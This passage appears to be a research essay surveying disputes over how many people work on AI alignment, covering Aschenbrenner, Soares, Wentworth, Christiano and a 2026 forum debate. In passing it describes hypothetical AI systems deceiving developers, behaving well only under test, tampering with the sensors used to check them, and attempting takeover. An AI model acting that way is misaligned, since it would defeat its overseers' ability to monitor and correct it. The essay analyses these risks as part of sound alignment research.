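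Aschenbrenner thought some researchers worked too far from real models. Christiano's group at the Alignment Research Center was developing "heuristic arguments", which he saw as an attempt to solve alignment through elaborate mathematical proofs. He respected Christiano, but noted that some of the biggest advances in deep learning had been simple tricks, such as the skip connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output and so makes deep networks easier to train. He expected alignment to progress in a similar way, so he also doubted that MIRI's abstract work on decision theory would help.

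The Alignment Research Center also tested models for dangerous capabilities. Aschenbrenner was very excited about this work but classified it as governance because it buys time without solving the technical problem. Applying that rule alone to McAleese's 2025 list would remove the 100 FTE working on evaluations, a sixth of the technical total.

He objected that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, was too slow. He compared it to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe when someone is about to switch the reactor on. He was glad people were doing it in case AGI took longer to arrive.

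He accepted that RLHF worked pretty well on the models of 2023, but thought it would probably fail on superhuman ones. He thought Constitutional AI had the same weakness, because Anthropic still used human feedback to make its models helpful.

That left iterative oversight, the companies' best guess at a plan. They would push methods like RLHF as far as possible, add scalable oversight, and eventually have roughly aligned systems do alignment research. Aschenbrenner called this the closest thing to a real plan and expected it to work in many possible futures, but he thought it should be "Plan B or Plan E". It relied on AI companies improvising well at the most dangerous moment, perhaps with less than a year between human-level and vastly superhuman AI. It might also leave unclear whether systems were safe, because each fix would appear to work until the next model failed in some new way.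 A company would then risk either releasing an unsafe system or holding back a safe one.

The work Aschenbrenner excluded falls on both sides of the middle of Martin's scale of difficulty, with RLHF and Constitutional AI near the bottom and theory near the top. Martin had described people who dismiss the work of anyone more optimistic than themselves, but Aschenbrenner also dismissed work designed for a harder problem than he expected. His rule about whose work counted therefore reflected a view about method, that alignment needs new techniques and that people will find them by experiment.

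His one detailed example of promising work was a paper on detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgements of its answers. The method looks inside the model for a pattern with the logical properties of truth, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. People don't need to know the right answers to look for such a pattern, so the method might still work on a superhuman model. Researchers could already test it on existing models. Aschenbrenner had discussed these ideas for years with Collin Burns, who worked on the paper and helped him write the essay, so his example was not a neutral sample of the field.

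### Why he was optimistic

Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 20 years at about 5%. He stressed that this was still incredibly high, but it is far below the 99% he associated with the field's "doomers".

The 5% figure is a poor guide to how hard he thought alignment was, because it combines several probabilities. Very powerful AI has to arrive within 20 years, alignment has to remain unsolved, and someone has to deploy the system anyway with disastrous results. Someone who gave these hypothetical chances of 50%, 40% and 25% would also arrive at 5%, while thinking alignment had a 40% chance of failing.

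Aschenbrenner had doubts about the first and last steps. He expected automation to stop at about 90% of tasks, short of the full automation of research that would transform the world. In a companion essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, he predicted that society would react to AGI as it had reacted to covid in early 2020, when America went from indifference to lockdown within weeks. He thought the response would probably be clumsy, but that companies might be unable to release a superhuman system until there was broad agreement that it was safe. A convincing solution to alignment would then be worth a lot of money, so companies would have a reason to hire more people to look for one.

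His statements about alignment itself are better evidence of optimism. He called alignment a solvable machine-learning problem on which researchers could now run experiments. He also argued that the lack of progress did not show the problem was intractable, because the effort spent on it so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4.

Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty shows when that argument holds. Suppose alignment might need anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with belief spread evenly over the logarithm, and the field had spent 1,500. The chance that it would have succeeded by then is

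ln(1,500 / 1,000) / ln(1,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 6%,

so its failure is weak evidence of anything. If 100 researcher-years might have been enough, the chance rises to 29%, and failure becomes a fair reason to think the problem is harder than it first seemed. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works for someone who always expected alignment to need a large effort. He clearly did, since he called for billion-dollar projects on the scale of the Moon landing.

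It also helps explain what he meant by "nobody". He was glad that all this research was happening and thought some of it might succeed, so he can't have given it a weight of zero. If 150 of the 300 worked on iterative oversight and he gave their work an average weight of 0.4, they would add 60 to his effective headcount. He complained that the field had no main plan good enough for the stakes, and 60 people is far fewer than an effort on the scale of the Moon landing would need.

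### Critics in the comments

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought Aschenbrenner was at least as confused about where the difficulties lie as the researchers he criticised. Kulveit asked how similar Aschenbrenner thought current systems were to dangerous ones. If the problems of superhuman AI are continuous with those of current models, researchers can study them by experiment, but otherwise experiments on current models won't settle much. Kulveit found passages in Aschenbrenner's essay that supported each view.

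Aschenbrenner has a partial answer, which is that the problem can be continuous even if a particular solution is not. Lying is the same problem in a weak model and a strong one, but a fix that relies on people catching the lie stops working once people can no longer detect it. Kulveit held roughly this view too, so the two disagreed less than his tone suggests.

But Kulveit's question is harder to answer because, in a footnote to the essay, Aschenbrenner expected most of the existential risk to come from the much more alien systems that the first AGI systems would go on to build, rather than from those first systems themselves. The later systems would have the least in common with the models available for experiments, so his case for empirical work is weakest for the systems he thought most dangerous. Judgements about present and future systems can also differ widely. In *Alignment remains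 a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about alignment in the future.

Evan Gaensbauer objected that the criticisms of iterative oversight apply to every other approach. Any approach might fail or leave people unsure whether it had worked, and none should be the only plan, as most researchers already admit. His objection is largely right. The honesty detector that Aschenbrenner praised was a prototype, and it too had no clear path to a full solution within five years. But Aschenbrenner's more specific worry, that the companies were postponing the hardest decisions until they had the least time to make them, does not apply equally to all research.

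Gaensbauer also suggested why so few people did the kind of work Aschenbrenner wanted. Alignment research on advanced models often means helping to advance them, especially inside companies, and many researchers feared that this would raise the risk. They might be wrong, but on this account they had avoided experimental work deliberately.

Jonas Hallgren disputed the description of the field, saying that most of the 300 were not doing "blue-sky" theory. McAleese's later figures give him some support. Even with MIRI's former researchers included, agent foundations would have been only about 3% of his technical total for 2025. Other categories may include theorists too, and the field had changed since 2023, but it seems unlikely that pure theory made up a large share of it then. Hallgren added that Christiano's theory did draw on evidence. Christiano imagines in detail how a proposed method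 would play out, looks for where it fails, and uses what he finds to decide what to study next.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agreed with about 80% of the essay but rejected its central premise. He thought no AI could be aligned with all people, companies, countries and animal species, because their interests conflict. He also worried that faith in a coming solution encourages companies to press ahead with AI development. One commenter replied that aligning a superintelligence with almost any ordinary person would still be acceptable for humanity. Aschenbrenner was aiming only for a narrower goal of this sort, so Miller's argument is mostly about a different problem. If even the narrower problem is impossible to solve, as another commenter suspected, hiring more alignment researchers is pointless and their small number is no cause for concern.

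### From Plan B to the default plan

After about a year at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner returned to the subject in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length work he released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). His former colleague Aaronson wrote in a blog post, also called *Situational Awareness*, that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team by then.

In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner guessed that "maybe a few dozen serious researchers" were working on the problem, and repeated that nobody was on the ball. He was "incredibly bullish" about solving it, if anything more optimistic than in 2023.

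His view of the methods had changed. Iterative oversight, previously a Plan B or E, was now the default plan, and he gave it a reasonable chance of mostly working for somewhat superhuman systems. Those systems would then do the research needed to align much stronger ones. He still considered muddling through a terrible plan in some sense, given the stakes, but thought it might be the only one available. He had also become hopeful about looking for specific information inside a model, such as signs of lying, without fully reverse-engineering it. He still considered full reverse engineering an ambitious long shot.

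By that time he had helped run the kind of experiment he had asked for in 2023. He and his colleagues used a small model to supervise a larger one, to stand in for people supervising a superhuman system. The larger model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. The researchers could measure this because they knew the right answers. Nobody will have that check when a superhuman model answers questions that people can't, so the result shows that the approach is promising but not how far it would transfer to such a model.

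*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* accepts that alignment research is worth some people's time but considers it too unlikely to succeed soon for anyone to base their plans on it. Aschenbrenner would agree that the field is far from ready, but he concluded that it needed many more researchers. The response considers their number much less important than finding other ways to stay safe.

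Aschenbrenner's 5% should not be treated as his current estimate. He based it partly on doubt that full automation would arrive, but by November 2026 he was telling investors in his fund to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028", as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

Christiano, whose theoretical work Aschenbrenner had set aside, has also come to have a low opinion of the available methods. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and hoped that AIs would find a solution themselves. Someone could hold this view without being a pessimist. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But they could easily fail together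 if all three relied on present models resembling future ones.

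## Nate Soares and John Wentworth: most of the field avoids the hard part

Aschenbrenner thought too many alignment researchers worked on abstract theory and too few ran useful experiments. Nate Soares of MIRI had made almost the opposite complaint the year before. In *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge* (2022), he argued that most of the field was not trying to solve the problem he expected to kill everyone. He estimated that "3–6" people were doing the kind of research he thought most relevant, which is about 1 or 2% of the 277 technical FTE on McAleese's list for the same year.

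John Wentworth, an independent researcher, made a broader version of the complaint in December 2024 but gave no number. *PSA* made a similar one in 2026.

### Why a fix might stop working

The hard problem, for Soares, is that an AI's capabilities may generalise much further than its alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes highly capable in many areas unlike its training but its good behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way.

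His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more children, but people became intelligent enough to invent birth control. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AGI might similarly gain many of its abilities outside the training process that its developers use to correct it.

To show how little anyone knows about this, Soares imagines trying to build an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, unlike human values, and training could make a system good at producing diamond-like things in many environments. But he thinks nobody knows how to keep the system aiming at diamond after the sharp left turn. He would consider a solution an enormous advance because it would show how to direct a very capable system at any one thing.

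MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky (2022), argued in *AGI ruin* that developers won't be able to notice the failure and correct it, because alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Developers have to train such a system in safe conditions and rely on the results carrying over to dangerous ones, because they can't let it do something lethal and then penalise it.

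Some faults may also appear too late to study safely. A system has to be fairly capable before it can behave well just to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky reasoned that if this deception appears as early as the typical alignment problem of superintelligence, about half of those problems will first appear after the deception does.

He did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But they lack the time and the safe retries that science normally has. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

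Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that there would be a first critical try. But he rejected the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and said Yudkowsky often confused the two. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that weaker systems provide information, and that researchers might provoke some later problems early. He doubts that they could foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that last. The two therefore disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will apply to the critical try. Someone can accept that there is only one such try and still give substantial weight to work on current models.

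### The plans Soares reviewed

Soares wrote most of his review as imaginary conversations with other researchers. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their proposals, and he had shown only a few of the conversations to the people in them. He mainly asked whether a plan, if it succeeded, would help keep a system aimed at a chosen goal through the sharp left turn.

One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objected that truth is a much harder target to train an AI toward than diamond, since it depends on what the operators believe and on what counts as manipulating them. The plan also leaves open how truthfulness would survive the sharp left turn.

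Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on the truthfulness proposal, replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part. He thought it might leave society better placed to tackle alignment and draw talented people into research that overlaps with alignment. He agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. But he couldn't see the hard part clearly and feared that working on it directly would miss the point, so he preferred to build knowledge around it.

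Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an agenda associated with Christiano, would train a second system to report what the first one knows. If the first system began to consider deception, its developers could train that away. Soares gave two reasons why this might fail at the turn:

- The new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, so more of it might not fix the new faults quickly.
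- The first system's concepts might become unreadable. Someone scanning animal brains throughout evolution might learn to decode vision very well, then find those tools useless for reading a human's thoughts about topology.

If the second system did keep up, it might have to go through its own sharp left turn, and its developers would again need a way to keep it truthful.

Vivek Hebbar suggested that a perfect measure of good behaviour would make a system both more capable and better aligned at every step of training. Soares thought Hebbar was assuming that all the system's abilities come from training. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares expected that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain an AGI, leaving the whole alignment problem unsolved. He thought Drexler was trying to avoid the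 problem rather than solve it.

Soares said the same of political agreements, the approach Critch represented in the review. He supported attempts to get AI companies to cooperate, but thought the chance had passed around late 2015. Even a successful alliance would need a technical solution and leaders able to recognise one.

Stuart Armstrong's plan was to teach AIs to extend human concepts correctly to new situations, starting with image classifiers that ask for help when an image is ambiguous. Soares called this worth doing but could not see how it would give a highly capable AGI a goal in the first place. Armstrong answered that years of philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for now, and that practical experiments were now producing the theoretical insights.

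Soares's own tally covers about 15 approaches:

| Soares's verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks part of the hard problem | About 3 | MIRI-supported research, such as that of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant |
| Could help if it succeeds far beyond his expectations | 1, or 2 with very ambitious interpretability | Wentworth's natural abstractions |
| Mostly misses the hard problem but might add some safety | About 2 | Armstrong's plan, interpretability as it stood in 2022 |
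| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more | Truthful AI, ELK, AI services, political agreements |

Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda starts from the idea that the structure of the world leads different minds to form many of the same concepts. If so, people might be able to find a familiar concept inside an AI, even one with an alien mind, and point the AI at it. Soares doubted this but gave Wentworth credit for working on the real problem. The agenda added almost nobody to the headcount, though, because Wentworth was then spending most of his time on something else.

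About a fifth of the approaches earned full credit, compared with 1 or 2% of the people. This fits Soares's impression that researchers were spread very unevenly across the list.

### What the figure of three to six measures

Soares counted people who were aiming at the right problem, even if he expected them to fail. He thought research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would take a century, at the pace of the previous decade, to produce the understanding that alignment needs. His total of three to six people would therefore be even lower if he weighted each person by how much he expected their work to help.

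He wanted more attempts because each one raises the chance that at least one succeeds. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even if he doubted each agenda. If each agenda independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 3% with three agendas and 63% with a hundred.

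Soares acknowledged that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone in his top group. His count therefore depends heavily on one organisation's view of who is promising and may have missed people. One commenter had designed an agent that, under certain assumptions, provably won't try to kill everyone and still eventually matches human intelligence. The agent was far too slow to run, but the commenter was baffled that almost nobody in the effective altruism movement discussed it.

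Despite the small number, Soares denied that alignment was extraordinarily difficult. He called it "normally hard" and blamed his pessimism on how little effort was going into it. He may have thought that alignment needed only a moderate amount of effort, which is how Cotton-Barratt measured difficulty, but that the effort had to go into methods at levels 8 or 9 of Martin's scale, where fixes developed on weaker systems stop working.

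### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) tried to explain why researchers missed what Soares described. He compared the researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thought most AI safety researchers and activists had chosen problems they could make progress on, rather than problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

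Wentworth took it as given that a large majority of the field avoids the hard problems, and referred sceptics to Soares's review and to a series of his own. He wrote that arguing against every researcher's defence of their work would take hundreds of pages. His "large majority" is a judgement, since he gave no figure for how many people were working on the hard problems.

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection process, which he illustrates with Alice and Bob, two new computer science graduates who join a training programme. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AIs argue in front of a judge. He gets small but visible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

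This effect could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second give up. After three years about 6 are left on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 15%. As Wentworth acknowledged, this happens whether the easy work is useless or valuable. His model can explain why a field drifts towards tractable problems, but he needs Soares's argument, or something like it, to show that the drift is a mistake.

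Christiano said in 2022 that part of the reason for concern is how people chose the problem. Researchers in many fields choose problems that look solvable, but people chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

Wentworth thought a similar selection happens inside AI companies. He imagined a chief executive, "Sam", who wants to win the race to AGI and asks two experts for a safety strategy. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other has a view that might be read as permitting it. Sam adopts the second view as company policy, after changing it to favor racing even more. If this happens, beliefs about how hard alignment is influence which safety research gets funded, and the number of people working on easier problems depends partly on what executives prefer to believe.

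Wentworth also thought individuals turn away from hard problems before any funder intervenes. In his example, Carol realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that simpler problems are useful steps or that near-term AIs will solve the harder ones. Aschenbrenner had by then accepted leaving the harder problems to near-term AIs as the default plan.

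Wentworth wanted to recruit people who could see a way into the hard problems. He thought this took roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though he didn't insist on the qualification and had only an undergraduate degree himself. In the comments he explained that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can notice when a new problem resembles an old one and use the same tools. He wanted the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, like the people at ILIAD, a theory conference he admired.

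Wentworth blamed the present shortage on the effective altruism movement's university groups, which he thought mostly supplied ordinary science undergraduates. A commenter from the training programme MATS disputed this, saying that only about 20% of its participants in the previous four or so rounds had been undergraduates and about half had been working professionals. Another commenter asked whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs make progress on these problems. Wentworth's evidence that they do was his experience of meeting them.

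### From a hard core to a small headcount

Neither author lays the argument out step by step, but with Yudkowsky's premise added it runs roughly as follows:

1. At some threshold, an AI's capabilities will generalise much further than its alignment.
2. Alignment methods that work below the threshold fail above it.
3. Developers get only one try above the threshold, so they can't repair the failure.
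4. Research on present systems produces only methods that fail in this way, and little knowledge that would help to find better ones.
5. Current-model work therefore has a weight near zero, and a count of people working on the real problem should leave it out.

The difficulty prior is in step 1, which places alignment at level 8 or above on Martin's scale. Soares imagines an objection to this from a critic with intuitions like those of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who thinks Soares is overconfident about the sharp left turn. He replies that the hard problem arises by default, fairly robustly, and asks whether the critic has any specific ideas for tackling it. That is a fair question for someone who claims to have a plan, but a critic who only doubts that alignment is that hard can reach a different headcount without one.

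Under the effective headcount formula, someone who is 90% sure of the threshold and expects no transfer still gives a weight of 0.1 to current-model work that would otherwise count in full. They would have to be more than 99% sure to give it a weight below 0.01.

Soares's count avoids this difficulty because he counted attempts at one named problem. He considered solving it necessary but not sufficient, and he endorsed work on other real problems. Someone who thinks the sharp left turn is unlikely could therefore accept his figure of three to six. Wentworth judged nearly the whole field by the same standard, so his conclusion depends much more on being sure of step 1.

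Theorists also disagree about what the hard part of alignment is. A commenter noted that the lists of core problems behind Wentworth's argument all differ, so most people's view of the core must be wrong. Someone who refuses to leave a hard problem might therefore spend years on an irrelevant one. The commenter guessed that this kind of persistence had historically done about as much damage as streetlighting.

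### The charge of a nirvana fallacy

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, sympathised with the complaint about streetlighting but accused Wentworth of the nirvana fallacy, or dismissing real progress because it falls short of a complete solution. He compared Wentworth to the language researchers who once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. They were right about what the early networks lacked, but the networks still turned out to be major progress. Gao thought at least 90% of the papers at a big machine-learning conference did nothing to bring AGI closer, yet the field was advancing alarmingly fast. A lot of bad work therefore doesn't show that there is no good work.

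Wentworth agreed with the last point. He complained that the bad work in alignment was also the most popular. He proposed judging research by its generality, meaning whether it will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem and several other things have changed in unpredictable ways. He saw no progress by that test in most research on aligning current kinds of AI.

Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in capabilities research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. This weakens Wentworth's argument from popularity, but Gao's analogy is limited because capabilities researchers could build a larger model and see whether it worked. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, alignment researchers can't safely run the test that matters most.

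### Do researchers really flinch?

Another commenter doubted that researchers turn away from hard problems as Carol does, since the community rewards people for discovering new difficulties. Nearly all the alignment researchers the commenter knew said they were working on the big problem, and about 90% seemed to be doing work that would help with it. The commenter gave Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center as examples, and argued that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince these people that their agendas were doomed. The commenter was pretty sure he couldn't.

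Wentworth replied that researchers protect the belief that their work is valuable, but rarely insist that it will solve alignment. When he explains why an approach isn't enough, they usually say that it could still be part of a larger solution or a step towards a better one. This may describe many conversations accurately, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for working on part of a problem would say the same thing.

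Others had different impressions. One person who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years thought the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work. Another suggested that over 90% of the money given for this research went to people who didn't seriously claim it would plausibly prevent disaster, but added "citation needed". The two 90% figures, applied to McAleese's 604 technical FTE for 2025, would mean that either about 540 or fewer than 60 people were working on the real problem. Neither figure comes from a survey, and the more favourable one covers only one person's acquaintances.

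A commenter who mostly agreed with Wentworth conceded that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from easier ones, but said it would take a very long time. On this view, present research does help with the real problems, but it counts for little because time is short.

### Interpretability as an exception

Soares and Wentworth both make an exception for interpretability. Soares wanted people to put more effort into it, but thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AGI had a design that people could aim at a goal, and the tools gave people enough understanding to aim it. He thought all three conditions were unlikely. He expected interpretability to help mainly by strengthening some other plan, though he would count researchers who seriously pursued the ambitious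 version as working on the hard problem.

Gao argued that interpretability could be a first step towards a general solution, as GPT-2 was for capabilities, or could be a dead end. Wentworth basically agreed. He thought that 90% of interpretability work was bad, but that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as people seemed to have.

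This concession matters for a headcount because McAleese's 2025 list has 122 FTE in interpretability and only 8 in agent foundations. Adding just the tenth of interpretability that Wentworth thinks is good would raise the total from 8 to about 20, and adding all of it would raise it to 130.

Gao also suggested four other kinds of work that might carry over:

- deliberately building models with faults such as deception, to study how they arise
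- studying why neural networks generalise as they do
- making the models that score an AI's behaviour harder to exploit
- scalable oversight

Wentworth considered all four basically useless for aligning systems significantly smarter than people, even indirectly through AIs that help with alignment research. He made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn, mostly because it might help with interpretability.

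### Later statements

In January 2025, Wentworth published a case against research on AI control. A commenter who shared his worries had complained that critics on their side kept repeating one general objection without engaging with particular papers, and he welcomed the post. Wentworth replied that he still expected almost nobody to do anything useful as a result. He found no underlying model in the writing on control that he could argue with, so he wrote mainly for people who already sensed something was wrong with it.

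Two people later assessed his postmortem for LessWrong's review of posts from 2024, and disagreed. One, who gave it −4 points, noted that the field was growing every year, including many agent-foundations approaches, and thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation. This reviewer also thought most of the post expressed a taste for physics-like research. Even people involved in ILIAD disagreed about the post.

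The other reviewer gave it +4 and praised its account of streetlighting and flinching, but questioned whether alignment researchers should all be trying to solve one given problem. The reviewer thought people with good enough research taste could also do great work by following their curiosity towards a deep scientific understanding of AI.

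## The 2026 dispute over whether almost nobody works on superintelligent alignment

On 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett posted *PSA*, which said that, as far as they knew, most of the AI safety community was not directly working out how to align superintelligent AI. They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the community was. Their claim was milder than Soares and Wentworth's complaint that most researchers avoid the hard part of alignment, and they took no position on whether it was bad news. Both work on AI safety, but neither works on alignment.

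They gave a short list instead of a headcount. It originally named the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Sequent, an organisation launched the day before, and some scattered people at universities or working independently, several of them around Berkeley. They later added parts of Google DeepMind and two question marks.

They classed most other safety research as indirect, including capability evaluations, risk assessment, control, policy and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. They thought research into how misalignment arises should perhaps count in part. They also acknowledged that "production alignment" (making current models behave well) might help with more ambitious alignment work.

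The original title said that almost nobody was working on alignment. Nguyen and Barnett later changed this to "directly working on superintelligent alignment" and called the old title unnecessarily provocative. In a note added to *PSA*, they wrote that much or all of the other safety work also aims, less directly, at a future in which superintelligent AI is aligned. They had no strong opinion about exactly where to draw the line, but maintained that not much work "unarguably" tries to figure out superintelligent alignment directly.

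This makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. If a count includes only work that nobody disputes, it shrinks whenever people start arguing about what qualifies, even if no one changes jobs. Commenters soon disputed some of the work on the list too.

### What the listed groups do

ARC wants to predict how a neural network will behave by analysing the network itself instead of running it many times. Someone who tests a model on a thousand inputs has to assume that it will behave similarly on other inputs. This assumption is dangerous if the model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

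In the pipeline ARC hopes to build, researchers would watch a model during training and record structure as it forms. They would use this to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, without first having to see a failure, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats random sampling, on average, for a simple type of network with random weights. The pipeline also needs a precise definition of good behaviour, which one ARC researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

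The group is tiny. ARC's staff page names five full-time researchers, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the agenda 1 to 10 FTE.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Sequent brought together researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up. Sequent changed its name to Resolution two weeks after it launched. According to Irving, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a formal verification company had started using the name Sequent about a month before they did.

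Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in testing will carry over to situations people can't easily control. Some of its research seeks a better scientific understanding of deep learning, and some seeks asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low, given enough training time and data. It would prove this under simplifying assumptions, because it doesn't expect to prove it for neural networks, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

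Its launch post names seven founders and gives a target of 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. Even 40 would be eight times ARC's research staff, so a list that supports "almost nobody" in 2026 might no longer support that claim in 2028.

Nguyen and Barnett counted Google DeepMind's work on agent foundations and some of its work on debate. They gave no details about the scattered individuals, but one commenter thought they could be especially valuable, since researchers who work apart are more likely to try different ideas. Resolution is taking the opposite approach, arguing that groups in separate organisations might share ideas only every six months, which allows very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

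### Christiano's "few hundred"

Paul Christiano, whose research bet is the first entry on the list, disagreed in a long reply. He estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, such as scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, red teaming of models' behaviour, and the study of how traits such as honesty generalise to new situations. He thought many of the techniques and lessons from this work would remain important as AI becomes more powerful.

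Christiano agreed that far more effort goes into incremental improvements than into methods that would keep working at any level of capability, and he thought AI researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate those methods. But he called it a stretch to say that incremental work isn't alignment. He accepted a distinction between detecting misalignment and making systems more aligned, but he would still say that people who do either are working on alignment. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give faults so they can study them.

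He explained more of his reasoning later that summer, on becoming ARC's executive director again. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, guesses that there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By this he means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He sorts the large majority of current alignment research into three categories, each of which could fail:

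| Research | Aim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and shaping generalisation | Adjust training so that good behaviour carries over | Very capable models pursue whatever training rewards, however developers set it up |
| Preventing malicious behaviour | Monitor and contain AI, or avoid rewarding takeover attempts | People can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out |
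| Detecting misalignment | Find the problem through evaluations or interpretability | Developers find it but have no method that can fix it |

Methods in the same category would tend to fail together. ARC's approach is meant to work even if the methods for shaping generalisation fail, and Christiano considers it the most promising single backup plan. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

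Yet he thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a little effort on fundamentally new methods. This is consistent with his choice of job, because someone choosing a project has to ask what they would add to the work already under way, whereas a headcount includes everyone whose work helps. A backup plan with five researchers can be the best place for one more person even if most of the field should work on the main plan.

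Christiano's odds give an effective headcount far above almost nobody. Suppose 300 people do direct alignment work in his sense, and existing methods have a 75% chance of lasting until AI is broadly superhuman. If their work counts fully in that case and not at all otherwise, the effective headcount is 225. For it to be 10, the chance that the methods break down first would have to be about 97%. Even if the methods broke down, Christiano wouldn't give the work zero weight, because he thinks it would buy time to find another approach, though probably months or years rather than decades.

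The other 70 to 80% includes cases where things go badly, because he thinks companies could still fail to apply workable methods well enough. He thinks most technical people should work on reducing this risk. His estimate covers all existing methods together, whereas the 50% limit in his interview with Patel applied to each approach separately and to controlling a superintelligence.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that most alignment work fit none of the three categories. The commenter said it mostly consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, writing documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its models, and developing RLHF. Christiano replied that he counted such adjustments as shaping generalisation. The commenter answered that this category would then cover almost all alignment research, because adjusting training environments is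 a large part of machine learning research in general.

Christiano's few hundred can't include everyone who does this, since Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment alone was more than 500 FTE. He therefore also counts only some of the people who train current models, but he doesn't say which ones.

### Disputes over the word

Other commenters on *PSA* asked why the list included some kinds of research but left out similar ones. One asked why ARC's "ambitious, speculative version" of interpretability counted when building on existing interpretability methods did not. This commenter would also have counted work on models' honesty and character, on getting models to follow a written specification, and on the science of misalignment. It seemed to the commenter that the list excluded researchers who had any contact with the most advanced models.

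Someone replied that deciding which instructions to put in a model's system prompt has little to do with aligning a superintelligence. That may be true, but system prompts are an easy case to exclude, and the reply doesn't explain why interpretability is excluded. Christiano, by contrast, thinks ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which seeks explanations strong enough to train against, is quite similar to ARC's agenda and should be judged the same way, though he considers it less likely to succeed. He classes less ambitious interpretability under shaping generalisation and detecting misalignment. By his standard, some people who study real models belong on the list alongside ARC.

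A commenter couldn't see why Nguyen and Barnett included debate if they left out other work on current kinds of AI. The commenter argued that debate clearly won't work at every level of capability and that it only produces rewards. A reward can reinforce a good answer without ensuring that the model learned the intended goal, so debate needs either doubtful assumptions or another technique as well. Resolution, which includes debate in its plans, acknowledges that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe outcomes that exist in theory. It hopes that learning theory will show which outcomes training does reach.

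Much of this confusion comes from an ambiguity that another commenter identified. "Superintelligent alignment" could refer to either of two goals:

- **Indefinitely scalable alignment** means techniques intended to work for AI of any capability.
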